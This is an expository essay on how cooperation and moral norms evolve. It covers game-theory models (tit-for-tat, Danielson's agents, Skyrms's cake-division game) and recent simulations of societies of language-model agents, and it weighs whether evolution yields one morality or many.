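Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 9 in total, with nothing from the first round and 1 from each of the other nine.

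| Total over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection earns | 14 | 10 |

If *x* is the share of tit-for-tat players and everyone meets at random, the average payoffs are

tit-for-tat: 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 21*x*

constant defection: 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 + 4*x*

Tit-for-tat earns more than defection when 17*x* > 1, where *x* is its share of the population, so it spreads once that share exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent. At 5 per cent it earns 10.05 while defectors earn 10.2, and it dies out. At 10 per cent it earns 11.1 while defectors earn 10.4. In the generational version, a starting share of 10 per cent rises to only 10.6 per cent in the first generation, but it reaches 31 per cent after ten, passes one half in the thirteenth and exceeds 99 per cent after twenty.

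Tit-for-tat never earns more than its partner in any single match. It spreads because its players do well with one another, and they meet more often as they become common. In a game of *n* rounds, it spreads only if its share of the population exceeds 1/(2*n* − 3), which is 1/3 for three rounds and 1/197 for a hundred. In a game of two rounds it cannot spread.

Rare cooperators have more trouble spreading when players meet at random. If tit-for-tat players met each other in slightly more than one match in 21, as members of a family might, even a few of them could spread. Relatedness has this effect in Hamilton's rule.

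A population of tit-for-tat players can become vulnerable to defectors without anyone in it becoming less cooperative. A player who always cooperates also earns 30 in every match there, so selection doesn't keep such players out, and their share can rise by chance. If they make up a share *y* of the population, a newly arrived defector earns 50 against each of them and 14 against each of the others, or 14 + 36*y* on average. This exceeds 30 once *y* is greater than 4/9, and defectors can then spread and bring down the norm that protected the unconditional cooperators.

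### Danielson's agents and the one-shot game

Tit-for-tat needs a second round to respond, but Danielson wanted cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He built on the philosopher David Gauthier's argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would do well to become someone who cooperates with others of the same disposition, as long as people can recognize one another's dispositions. Danielson wrote such agents as short computer programs and let each program examine the other's decision rule before choosing a move.

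His conditional cooperator cooperates with agents that will cooperate with it and defects against the rest. A tougher agent, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only when its own cooperation is necessary to obtain the other's. It therefore defects against an agent that would have cooperated anyway. With the same payoffs as before, the row player earns:

| | Defector | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
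|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

In a mixture of defectors and conditional cooperators, a defector always earns 1, while a conditional cooperator earns 1 + 2*x*, where *x* is the share of its own kind. Conditional cooperation therefore spreads from any starting share. The reciprocal cooperator does as well as the conditional one except against unconditional cooperators, where it earns 5 instead of 3, so selection favours exploiting unconditional cooperators for as long as any remain. Danielson later described this as common in the field, where experiments and simulations tend to raise the importance of reciprocity and fairness at the expense of altruism.

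Reading another program's disposition is difficult. If two conditional cooperators each run the other's program to see what it will do, each run starts another, and neither ever reaches a decision. A program can avoid this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but then it defects against a program that differs only in a variable name.

Game theorists object that Danielson changed the game and so solved an easier problem than the one he had set himself. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither player can influence the other's choice. If my disposition is visible and affects your move, then choosing a disposition is itself a move in a larger game. In that game, being a conditional cooperator is the better choice, so the players face no dilemma.

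The objection is correct about the mathematics. Danielson acknowledged that Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms, who later applied evolutionary game theory to ethics, expected less of ethics than his book had. However, the larger game may describe some machines quite well, because programs can show each other their code, which people cannot do with their characters. Cooperation then depends on how reliably an agent can read the other's code and whether a cheat can imitate a cooperator.

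A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. A defector deceives a conditional cooperator with probability *q*, and then earns 5 while its victim earns 0. Conditional cooperation now spreads only if

*x* > *q*/(2*p* − 3*q*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the threshold is 1/15, close to the 1/17 for ten rounds of tit-for-tat. Raising *q* to 0.3 raises the threshold to 1/3, and once *q* reaches 0.45 conditional cooperation cannot spread. Selection would favour defectors that are better at imitation, and could therefore destroy the norm.

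### Commitment, punishment and apology

Later models replaced perfect mind-reading with abilities that agents could plausibly have. Luís Moniz Pereira, one of the two computer scientists behind the trolley-problem program, studied such abilities with The Anh Han. In *Evolutionary Machine Ethics Synopsis*, Han and Pereira survey their models of intention recognition, commitment, revenge, apology, forgiveness and guilt, and report that each leads to more cooperation than evolves in the same kind of population without it.

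An agent that recognises intentions estimates from experience what its partner means to do, then chooses its own move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such agents prevailed against tit-for-tat and against win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They prevailed even when moves sometimes went wrong and recognising intentions took points off their score.

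Commitment can support cooperation in a game played only once. Before playing, a proposer pays to arrange an agreement under which anyone who accepts and then defects must pay compensation. Han and Pereira found that proposers become common when the benefit of the joint venture justifies the cost of arranging the agreement and the compensation is high enough.

The payoffs from the earlier examples show why. Suppose an agreement costs 1 to arrange and two proposers share the cost, so that each earns 2.5. A cheat who accepts the agreement and defects earns 5 minus the compensation. If the compensation is 2, the cheat earns 3 and does better than the honest proposers. The compensation must exceed 2.5 for the cheat to do worse than them. If arranging the agreement cost more than 4, two proposers would each earn less than the 1 that each of two defectors earns, so the agreement would not be worth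 arranging.

Higher compensation helps only up to a point, which Han and Pereira put at roughly the cost of the arrangement plus the benefit of cooperation. If these were 1 and 4, a compensation of 5 would work about as well as one of 50. They conclude that contracts do not need extreme penalties for small breaches, and that such penalties might only discourage people from signing.

Intention recognition and commitment can partly replace each other. Agents that can judge intentions confidently and accurately do better without agreements, because arranging them reduces their payoff. Otherwise, agreements may be the only way to reach a high level of cooperation. People do something similar when they trust friends but want agreements with strangers, although the models have no such distinction built in.

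Punishment after the event is another option, but it often has to be very severe to work. Prior agreements reduce the severity needed, and punishment deals with players who avoid having to compensate others by refusing every agreement. Han and Tom Lenaerts found that a strategy that randomly mixes the two can produce more cooperation than either alone.

Punishment and commitment also interact over time. In some populations, defectors punish cooperators, which can stop cooperative punishment from evolving. Players who propose commitments hold these defectors back, because the proposers can collect compensation from anyone who breaks an agreement. Cooperators who punish defectors can then replace the proposers, since they maintain cooperation without spending resources on agreements. The final population contains few proposers, although cooperation might not have become established without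 them.

Agreements have a further weakness in groups. If several people commit to a public good such as a shared food store and others refuse, the committed members can cancel the project, but then they lose its benefits too. Han and Pereira found that restricting free-riders' benefits often works better, especially in large groups and when the good is very valuable, even if the restriction takes some resources.

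Apology is useful because agents make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A payment from the offender, which the victim accepts before cooperating again, could end the cycle. But if the payment is too small, a player can defect on purpose and apologise every time. With these payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating, so an apology is worth accepting only if the payment is more than 2 points.

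Guilt raises the problem of visibility again. Han and Pereira leave emotions out of their models, so guilt has to be something like a rule that makes an agent lower its own payoff after defecting. An agent with this rule does worse than one without it unless others can detect its guilt and treat it better as a result.

These models are good evidence about which arrangements make cooperation advantageous. Their moral terms mean less than they usually do, since an apology is a payment and an intention is a predicted move. Han and Pereira also write that moral agents designed to recognise intentions will be able to maintain high levels of cooperation in a society. That seems too confident, because it assumes that real agents will face payoffs like those in the models and will judge one another accurately enough.

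### Societies of language models

In recent experiments, researchers have simulated populations of agents built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. These agents can read the rules of a game in English and write out a strategy for playing it. The network usually stays fixed during the experiment. The agents differ in their instructions or strategies, and selection acts on this text.

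Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game about reputation in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents begin with 10 units each. In every round, the program pairs them off, and one member of each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives double the amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds and never meet the same partner again, so no agent can repay a gift directly. If every agent always gave everything, the average holding would reach 30,720 units.

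A giver can see what its partner gave in the previous round, what that partner's own partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. In the classic theory of such games, helping those with a good record is stable against free-riders when

*qb* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit of a gift, *c* its cost and *q* the probability of knowing the other's record. It has the form of Hamilton's rule, with knowledge in place of kinship. The same weakness appears as in the tit-for-tat population, since agents that help everybody do equally well among cooperators and can let free-riders back in. More elaborate norms avoid this by treating a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation as justified.

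After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models. Average holdings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o.

Cooperation took off in three of the five runs with Claude, where the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its units. It failed in the other two, where the first generation gave 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial generosity, below which a society ends in mutual defection. This would resemble the 1/17 threshold for tit-for-tat, but five runs are too few to establish that it exists.

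The researchers also let givers spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's units. Claude agents became richer on average and punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, while Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent and became much poorer. The same punishment rule can therefore support cooperation in one population and harm another.

It is unclear how much of this is due to evolution. In the most successful run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make any strategy more generous when rewriting it, generosity will rise even if selection has no effect. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out.

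Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing control, although they did not study moral traits. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did long multiplications for money. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not plan for survival.

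In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) the agents wrote, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although the market did not penalise accuracy. The agents' shorter answers left out the working. The predator robots similarly lost the ability to avoid walls once it no longer affected their scores.

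The control condition removed agents at random, but accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, perhaps because the model tends to add careful instructions when it rewrites a prompt. With ten runs this rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. Without the control, a researcher might have credited all of the rise in that market to selection. A researcher could make the same mistake about a rise in generosity in a society of Claude agents.

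### A simulated hunter-gatherer society

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, placed language-model agents in a richer world and gave them explicit moral dispositions. The agents live in a prehistoric society and must keep their health above zero. They can gather plants safely or hunt animals for more food at greater risk, and a hunt usually needs about four agents to be reliable. They can also talk, give health to others, rob, fight and have children. No agent lives longer than 20 time steps, and each run lasts up to 80.

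Each run starts with two agents of each of four types. A few paragraphs of instructions define the type:

- Universal agents care about everyone, including those who have hurt them, and never rob or fight.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who care about others in return.
- Kin-focused agents care only about their relatives.
- Selfish agents want to survive and have many children, but do nothing to help the children.

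Children inherit their parent's type without mutation, so no new types can appear and selection can only change the proportions of the original four. Zhou and colleagues ran the society 20 times in four settings, using GPT-5-mini. In the baseline, food is plentiful, agents have two rounds of talking and sharing before each round of production, and everyone can see everyone else's type. The other settings reduce the food, cut the talking to one round, or hide the types. The table shows the number of runs in which at least one agent of each type was alive at the end.

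| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline, where they accepted help from universal agents and used their surplus for their own families. Two other models gave similar results in the baseline. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared within their own coalitions and kept free-riders out, and selfish agents sometimes attacked one another as competitors.

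Zhou and colleagues attribute the changes in which type wins to what they call the "cost of moral judgement". Judging whether another agent is trustworthy takes time, and a mistake can exclude a useful ally. Universal agents help everyone, so they don't need to make these judgements, and their own behaviour is hard to misread. Reciprocal agents, like Danielson's conditional cooperators, have to judge correctly, so hiding agents' types should hurt them.

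The figures only partly support this. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types, but if their chance of survival had stayed at the baseline's one half, that would still happen one time in 16. Reciprocal agents survived in half of the runs with hidden types and only a quarter of the baseline runs, so hiding the types did not visibly hurt them. Zhou and colleagues also write that universal agents lead when there is less time to talk, but by their own counts reciprocal agents lead there, by three runs to two.

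Selfish agents did poorly partly because of how Zhou and colleagues defined them. A newborn starts with 3 of a possible 40 health points and usually needs food from a parent, but they instructed selfish parents not to give any. They compare this with fish and amphibians, which have many offspring and care for few of them. But a fish can lay thousands of eggs, while each birth in the simulation takes 10 health points from the parent. Even so, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones in the baseline.

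The instructions also supply some of the moral ideas. After each step, every agent has to fill in a memory form with entries for whether a successful hunter shared the meat fairly, whether he was a free-rider, and how to retaliate, so agents did not have to discover that a hunt raises questions of fairness. The simulation can therefore test which of four prepared moralities lasts longest in a given world, and Zhou and colleagues accept that each agent's conduct follows its instructions.

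### Larger groups and newer models

In two studies from 2026, models wrote complete strategies in advance, which other programs could then play thousands of times. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Twelve agents then competed in a Moran process, in which more successful agents are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces another agent, until only one attitude remained. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

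With four agents of each attitude, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style, and neutral agents did in the other two. Cooperative agents could also win from a minority. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive, the aggressive strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a direct prompt took over in only 12 per cent of runs, against the 67 per cent expected by chance. This fits the replicator calculation, in which tit-for-tat needs only 1/1,997 of the population to spread when matches last 1,000 rounds, as they did here.

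Mistakes reduced this advantage. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggressive agents with the same majority took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. Even the highest figure is not far above chance, so the aggressive agents had stopped losing without gaining a strong advantage.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger populations in which agents cannot identify one another. Each of 512 simulated users runs an assistant, choosing one of three models and either a selfish or a collective attitude. The assistants play in groups, and users then compare results. A user with payoff π₁ copies the choices of a randomly chosen user with payoff π₂ with probability

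1/(1 + e^(π₁ − π₂))

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so selection is weak. A user copies an equally successful user 50 per cent of the time, and the least successful possible user copies the most successful one only 73 per cent of the time. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game and group size. The table shows welfare as a percentage of the range from the worst possible total to the best.

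| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player can contribute 1 unit, which is doubled and divided equally among the group. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective users, who then do well enough for others to copy them, but this almost never happens in groups of 64.

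The results from Willis and colleagues are a useful corrective to the more optimistic findings on cooperation in pairs. They do not apply directly to assistants that can talk, build reputations or make agreements, because the study left these out. In Han and Pereira's models, agreements restore cooperation in groups.

### Morality from the training text

The main caveat for all these language-model societies is that the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing, including fables, sermons, contracts, newspaper stories about cheats and, very probably, explanations of tit-for-tat. Their developers then trained them further to behave acceptably. A model that rewards generosity and punishes free-riders in the first generation may therefore be reproducing attitudes from its training. The Lausanne robots, by contrast, started with random weights, so any honest signalling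 among them had to come from selection.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI models it fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while among Google's models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Affonso attributes the differences to how developers train their models. A simulated society's morals could therefore change when its agents run on a newer model, even if its environment stays the same.

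Language models can also respond to incentives in the opposite way to an evolving population. In a population where players imitate one another, larger payoffs strengthen selection and favour defection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares this prediction with the behaviour of five language models, which, taken together, became more cooperative as the payoffs grew. The comparison is only descriptive, because the models were fixed and not under selection, but it suggests their cooperation has a different source.

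Some of it may come from the models recognising a famous game. One of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompting styles disguised the prisoner's dilemma as an ordinary situation such as a trade negotiation. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive and none made mistakes, the disguise raised the share of runs won by aggressive agents for all four models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 24 to 65 per cent, about what chance would give. The disguise may also have changed the strategies in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

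The caveat matters less for studies of whether competition will preserve or erode human morality in agents that already carry it. Such studies are useful because developers already release agents of this kind. Willis and colleagues, for example, do not need to assume that their assistants began as blank slates. The caveat is much more serious for Zhou and colleagues, who want to explain why human beings became moral. Experiments on agents that already understand fairness, loyalty and betrayal can show which of these dispositions survives in a harsh environment, but not how creatures without that understanding would have acquired it. The simple robots and the two-strategy equations are still better evidence on that question.

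## Why evolution produces many moralities

Some of the Lausanne populations of clones evolved to light up near food and others near poison. Many differences between evolved populations come from differences in their environments, but this one cannot, because the populations evolved under identical rules. A designer who dislikes the evolved conduct needs to know its source, because sometimes she will have to change the rewards and sometimes it may be enough to start again with a different mix of agents.

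### Payoffs, starting points and chance

Small differences in payoffs can decide whether cooperation is easy or hopeless. Brian Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates this with two men in a rowing boat, an example that goes back to David Hume. If each man has his own pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each does better by rowing, whatever the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so rowing helps only if the other rows too. If each has his own pair of oars again, but both are very tired and no dinner is waiting, each prefers to rest, whatever the other does.

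In Skyrms's numbers, a cooperator earns 3 with another cooperator and 1 with a defector in all three games. Only the defector's earnings change.

| Game | Defector meets cooperator | Defector meets defector | Result if agents meet at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's delight | 2 | 0 | Everyone cooperates |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 2 | Depends on the starting mix |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | Everyone defects |

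In the stag hunt, cooperators take over if they start as more than half of the population, and otherwise they die out. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a game of this kind, which is why tit-for-tat needs a minimum share of the population before it can spread. With Skyrms's payoffs and a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one, that minimum is two-thirds. Under these same rules, a population that begins evenly split ends in universal defection, while one that begins with 70 per cent tit-for-tat players ends with only tit-for-tat players.

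Chance also affects the outcome. In the two-weight network, several dispositions earned the same score, so random mutations determined which one a population ended up with. Chance can also push a population from one stable state to another if enough agents happen to change at once. Skyrms, who describes evolutionary game theory as "full of contingency", notes that some populations never settle and may instead cycle or follow a chaotic path.

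Starting points and chance matter much less in games with only one stable outcome. In the prisoner's delight, for example, any population that contains a few cooperators ends up cooperating. The variety is hardest to remove in games with many equilibria, and repeated games have a very large number of them.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem in game theory helps explain why evolution can produce many moralities. Suppose the same players meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and care enough about later rounds. Then any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player a higher average payoff than they could guarantee themselves if the others did their worst. The players keep to the pattern because the others will punish anyone who departs from it.

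In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects is sure of at least 1 per round. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round while Bob cooperates only in every second round, so that Ann averages 1.5 and Bob averages 4. If either departs from this arrangement, the other defects for ever, and the one who departed gets 1 per round from then on. When each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, neither gains by departing. Ann would much prefer full cooperation, which would give her 3 per round, but she cannot get it by refusing to go along. Arrangements in which Bob cooperates in two rounds out of three, or three out of four, are also equilibria, and there is no limit to the number of such patterns.

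This is the reasoning behind Danielson's phrase "a feasible moral norm". He thinks game theory has moved ethics from searching for the best strategy to the harder task of choosing among many workable ones. "Feasible" means only that a population following the norm could keep to it, which is true even of the arrangement between Ann and Bob. The theorem does not determine which norms will evolve, or how often. To work that out, researchers need to specify a game, a rule of change and a range of starting populations.

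### Dividing a cake

A useful small example is a bargaining game that Skyrms takes from the mathematician John Nash in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Two people have to divide a cake that neither has any special right to. Each writes down the share they want and hands it to a referee. If the shares add up to more than the whole cake, neither person gets any. Otherwise, each gets the share they asked for.

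Almost everybody claims half, and when people divided a dollar in one experiment, every pair split it equally. Rational self-interest does not explain this. If I expect you to claim two-thirds, my best reply is to claim one-third, and your best reply to that is two-thirds. Skyrms points out that every pair of positive claims adding up to the whole cake is a strict equilibrium, because anyone who changes their claim alone ends up worse off.

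In the evolutionary version, agents with fixed claims meet at random and leave offspring in proportion to the cake they get. Suppose only three claims exist.

| | Partner claims 1/3 | Partner claims 1/2 | Partner claims 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claiming 1/3 gets | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent claiming 1/2 gets | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent claiming 2/3 gets | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone claims half, everyone gets half. A newcomer claiming a third gets only a third, and one claiming two-thirds gets nothing, so neither can spread.

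Now suppose that half of the population claims a third and the other half claims two-thirds. The modest agents always get their third. The greedy agents get two-thirds when they meet a modest agent, which happens half the time, so they also average a third. A newcomer claiming half succeeds only against modest agents and averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is less than the residents earn, so it dies out. The proportions are also stable. If greedy agents rose to 60 per cent, they would average only 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, and would decline again.

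In the even split between greedy and modest agents, everyone, including the greedy, does worse than under the fair norm, where each would get half a cake. A quarter of all meetings are between two greedy agents, who waste the whole cake, and another quarter are between two modest agents, who leave a third of it unclaimed. Yet a small group cannot improve matters by claiming half. If all the newcomers replaced greedy agents, they would do better than the residents only once they made up more than a sixth of the population.

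In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated how often a population falls into this kind of trap. They applied replicator dynamics to 100,000 random starting mixtures in a finer version of the game, in which two agents divide ten dimes.

| Final state | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 | 62,209 |
| Some claim 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some claim 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
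| Some claim 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some claim 1, others 9 | 38 |

Fair division was the most common result for every number of slices tried, occurring in 57 to 63 per cent of runs, and very unequal divisions were always rare. This supports the idea that evolution favours fairness, but only as a tendency. The percentages also depend on treating every starting mixture of claims as equally likely, and nobody knows how claims were distributed in any real population before a norm existed.

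Occasional random experiments by individuals would eventually free a trapped population. The economist Peyton Young had proved that, as such experiments become rarer, the share of time the population spends at fair division approaches 100%. But Alexander and Skyrms were not satisfied with this explanation because they thought the escape would take a very long time. In a population of 10,000 stuck between claims of 4 and 6, about 1,334 of the agents claiming 6 would have to try claiming 5 at the same time.

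### Who meets whom

Alexander and Skyrms also put 10,000 agents on a square grid instead of having them meet at random. Each agent played against its eight nearest neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after an average of about 16 generations. All the exceptions began with fewer than 17 agents claiming half. When the researchers kept the copying rule but gave each agent eight random partners every generation, fair division took over in only about 68 per cent of runs, so the higher rate depended on agents interacting with their neighbours.

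Fairness spreads on the grid because fair agents at the edge of a fair patch collect more than the greedier agents they face. An agent just inside the edge has eight fair neighbours and collects 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. An agent across the edge that claims 6 gets nothing from its three fair neighbours, so it collects at most 30, even if its other five neighbours are all modest. The fair agents it faces collect 35, so it copies them. Alexander and Skyrms concluded that justice is "contagious".

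Neighbours come to resemble one another on the grid, so agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. In his book, Skyrms had simply assumed some correlation of this sort. He raised the chance of meeting one's own type from its share of the population, *p*, to

*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)

where *e* is 0 for random meetings and 1 if like always meets like. With *e* at 0.2, the state with greedy and modest agents virtually disappeared, and almost every mixture ended in fair division.

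D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced these results with a different model and then questioned the assumption. Only agents that claim half have a reason to seek out their own kind. Modest agents get a third whoever they meet, and greedy agents should avoid one another because they get nothing when they meet. When D'Arms and colleagues gave the preference for similar partners only to agents claiming half, the unequal outcome returned. When greedy agents could also avoid one another, by the same amount of 0.2, the set of starting points leading to inequality grew by about 67 per cent. Reducing the payoffs of agents that were choosy about partners made it about 13 per cent larger still, since modest agents accept any partner and so lose nothing.

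A calculation in the three-claim game shows why these details matter so much. It gives what a rare newcomer claiming half would earn in a population that has settled into greedy and modest agents, each earning a third.

| Who meets whom | Greedy share of residents | Newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets at random | 50% | 0.25 |
| Every type meets its own kind more often | 37.5% | 0.35 |
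| Only agents claiming half do so | 50% | 0.30 |
| Agents claiming half do so, and greedy agents avoid their own kind | 62.5% | 0.25 |

The newcomer beats the residents' 0.33 only if every type tends to meet its own kind. Greedy agents then waste more meetings on one another and become rarer, which leaves more modest partners for the newcomer. If greedy agents can avoid one another, their advantage over modest agents makes them more common, and the newcomer does no better than when all meetings were random.

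The criticism is convincing for agents that choose their partners. It is less convincing where similar agents meet for some other reason, as when offspring stay near their parents, and on the grid such clusters can form without any agent seeking them. D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that the game resembles much in real life, where people who fail to agree rarely lose what they are dividing, though they allowed that food may spoil while people argue over it. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, insisted that the bargaining game matters at least as much as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract. That seems right, since people who have cooperated still have to divide what they produced.

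By 2007 Skyrms was giving much more attention to arrangements in which unlike agents meet. He described a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which each agent carries one of two visible but otherwise meaningless tags. In one possible result, agents share equally with partners who have the same tag, while in mixed pairs one type always claims two-thirds and the other always accepts a third. No cake is wasted, so this arrangement is more efficient than the random mixture of greedy and modest agents. It is also a class system, which is how the modelers interpreted it. Someone who saw only meetings between agents with the same tag would conclude that the population had evolved a norm of equality.

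### Darwin's hive and the meaning of "a morality"

Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a creature's idea of right depends on how it lives. He thought that if people were raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, with nobody thinking of interfering. Worker bees kill or drive out the drones, or male bees, when the colony no longer needs them for mating.

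Darwin expected such people to have a conscience, with some feeling of right and wrong, though they would apply it to different acts. He thought this feeling was likely to appear in any sufficiently intelligent social animal, but that which acts seemed right or wrong would depend on the animal's way of life.

His example raises the question of what counts as a morality. Counting every equilibrium seems too generous, because a population of constant defectors would then have a morality, although none of them ever helps anyone or holds back for anyone's sake. But if a morality requires a sense of duty, then neither the Lausanne robots nor the agents in the cake game have one, and a model that contains only claims and payoffs cannot produce one.

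Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis on evolving moral machines, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), takes a middle position. It defines a moral reason as one that moral concepts naturally describe and that could plausibly belong to a moral theory. On this account, even a bee responds crudely to some moral reasons. A worker that dies by stinging an intruder sacrifices itself for the hive, and most human moral theories recognise a reason to make sacrifices for others. Humans respond to a much wider range of moral reasons, and more precisely.

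This account explains why the hive looks partly moral. Stinging the intruder and killing the drones both serve the colony, but only the stinging resembles anything people admire. However, the account uses human moral theories to decide what counts as morality, so a population whose norms had nothing in common with any of those theories would have no morality, however firmly its members upheld those norms. Some of the agreement among evolved moralities would then follow from how the account defines morality.

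It seems better to use "a morality" for a stable set of dispositions that governs conflicts of interest among agents, and that the agents support by how they respond to one another. Tit-for-tat players and Darwin's imagined bee-people then have a morality, but constant defectors do not. The greedy and modest agents are a borderline case, because their pattern avoids conflict in most meetings but nobody upholds it. Calling something a morality in this sense does not imply that it is good.

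### The case for convergence

Several writers think that evolution or learning would produce less variety than these examples suggest. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) make the most general argument in *From computational ethics to morality*. They model a person as a learner who observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward. If there are finitely many states and actions and rewards are bounded, a standard theorem guarantees that a best policy exists, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state. Under certain conditions, a learner can provably find this policy by trial and error. They call it an objective ethic. In their view, individuals or cultures differ because they reward different things, and taking the survival of humanity as the reward would yield one objective answer.

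The theorem is sound, but it applies to a single learner in a world whose rules stay fixed. In the cake game, the world consists of other agents, so the best claim depends on what they do. It is a half when everyone else claims a half, and two-thirds when everyone else claims a third. All the agents have the same reward, more cake, yet there are several stable ways to divide it. The proposal therefore explains only the variety that comes from different payoffs. Moving to a reward for humanity as a whole removes the conflict between agents by assumption, and somebody would still have to persuade each agent to pursue it.

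Gudmunsen argues that cooperation often gives animals a reproductive advantage, whether they help their relatives, hunt together or look after their young. Among chimpanzees, an animal's reputation for helping affects who will help it later. Closer social life in turn favoured animals with better emotional and social abilities, including some grasp of what others want. Gudmunsen suggests that designers of artificial moral agents should try to evolve similar abilities in machines by recreating some of the conditions under which our ancestors acquired them.

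Similar conditions would plausibly lead to similar abilities, but the suggestion is to reproduce one particular environment, which tells us little about what most environments would produce. It also fits awkwardly with Gudmunsen's reason for wanting such machines, that agents with their own nature and values could correct human biases. If evolution reliably led to human values, evolved machines would have few corrections to offer, and if it did not, we could not count on liking their values. Gudmunsen could reasonably answer that evolved agents may converge on the ability to respond to moral reasons while differing in their values, but this would mean accepting that there may be many moralities.

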